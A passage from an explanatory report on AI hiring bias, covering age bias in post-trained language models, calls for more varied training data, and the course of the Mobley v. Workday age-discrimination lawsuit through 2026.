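Developers may be able to keep the better matching without the extra age bias. In OLMo 3, the only model family whose intermediate versions the researchers examined, both appeared mainly in the first stage of post-training, but this does not prove that one requires the other. In Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, post-training slightly narrowed the age gap, although both models still favoured younger candidates. A developer could try different example answers and check both matching and age bias, though debiasing usually leaves some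 bias behind.

*Monocultural Biases* recommends that firms create their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets, and that regulators measure how much firms' biases overlap. Variety among models helps most if it keeps them from sharing the same prejudices. If models disagree only because some are worse at judging qualifications, rejections will be spread more evenly, but well-qualified applicants will be rejected more often.

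The experiment used short profiles instead of full CVs and followed the same procedure for every model. Decisions may agree less often when employers write their own instructions.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US lawsuit over shared hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells human-resources software, in a California federal court in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he says he applied through Workday's system for more than 100 jobs that he was qualified for but did not get. Some rejections came within an hour and outside business hours. Workday denies his allegations.

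In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. She held that the number and timing of the rejections, and his allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data, made it plausible that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. That finding is far from proof. If each employer independently rejected 98% of applicants, an average applicant would have a 13% chance of 100 rejections in a row.

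In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Workday had told the court that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system during the relevant period, Labor and Employment Law Insights reports. More than 15,000 people have since joined the claim.

Several rulings in 2026 went against Workday. In March, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (HR Dive), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). Between those rulings, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed one applicant's claim that such tools can infer illness or disability from proxies such as medical leave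 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday does not have to give the applicants its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protects it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The applicants therefore have to show adverse impact without the company's own tests. They can also expect less help from the government. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the president ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law.

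On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse the applicants' request for wider nationwide classes, which could cover millions of people. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

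In the pymetrics study, the models also differed between positions, yet they rejected the same people more often than would happen by chance, so separate models do not guarantee independent decisions. But the study found adverse impact at some positions and not at others, which fits Workday's argument that applicants' claims differ from one employer to the next.

A vendor and its customers can each blame the other for a biased rejection. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has limited this for employers with a law, in effect since 1 October 2026, that bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The court in the Workday case has not yet decided whether the company's software discriminated against anyone. On 9 March 2027 it will hear the request to break up the group of applicants claiming age discrimination. If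 Workday wins, those applicants will have to pursue their claims one by one.
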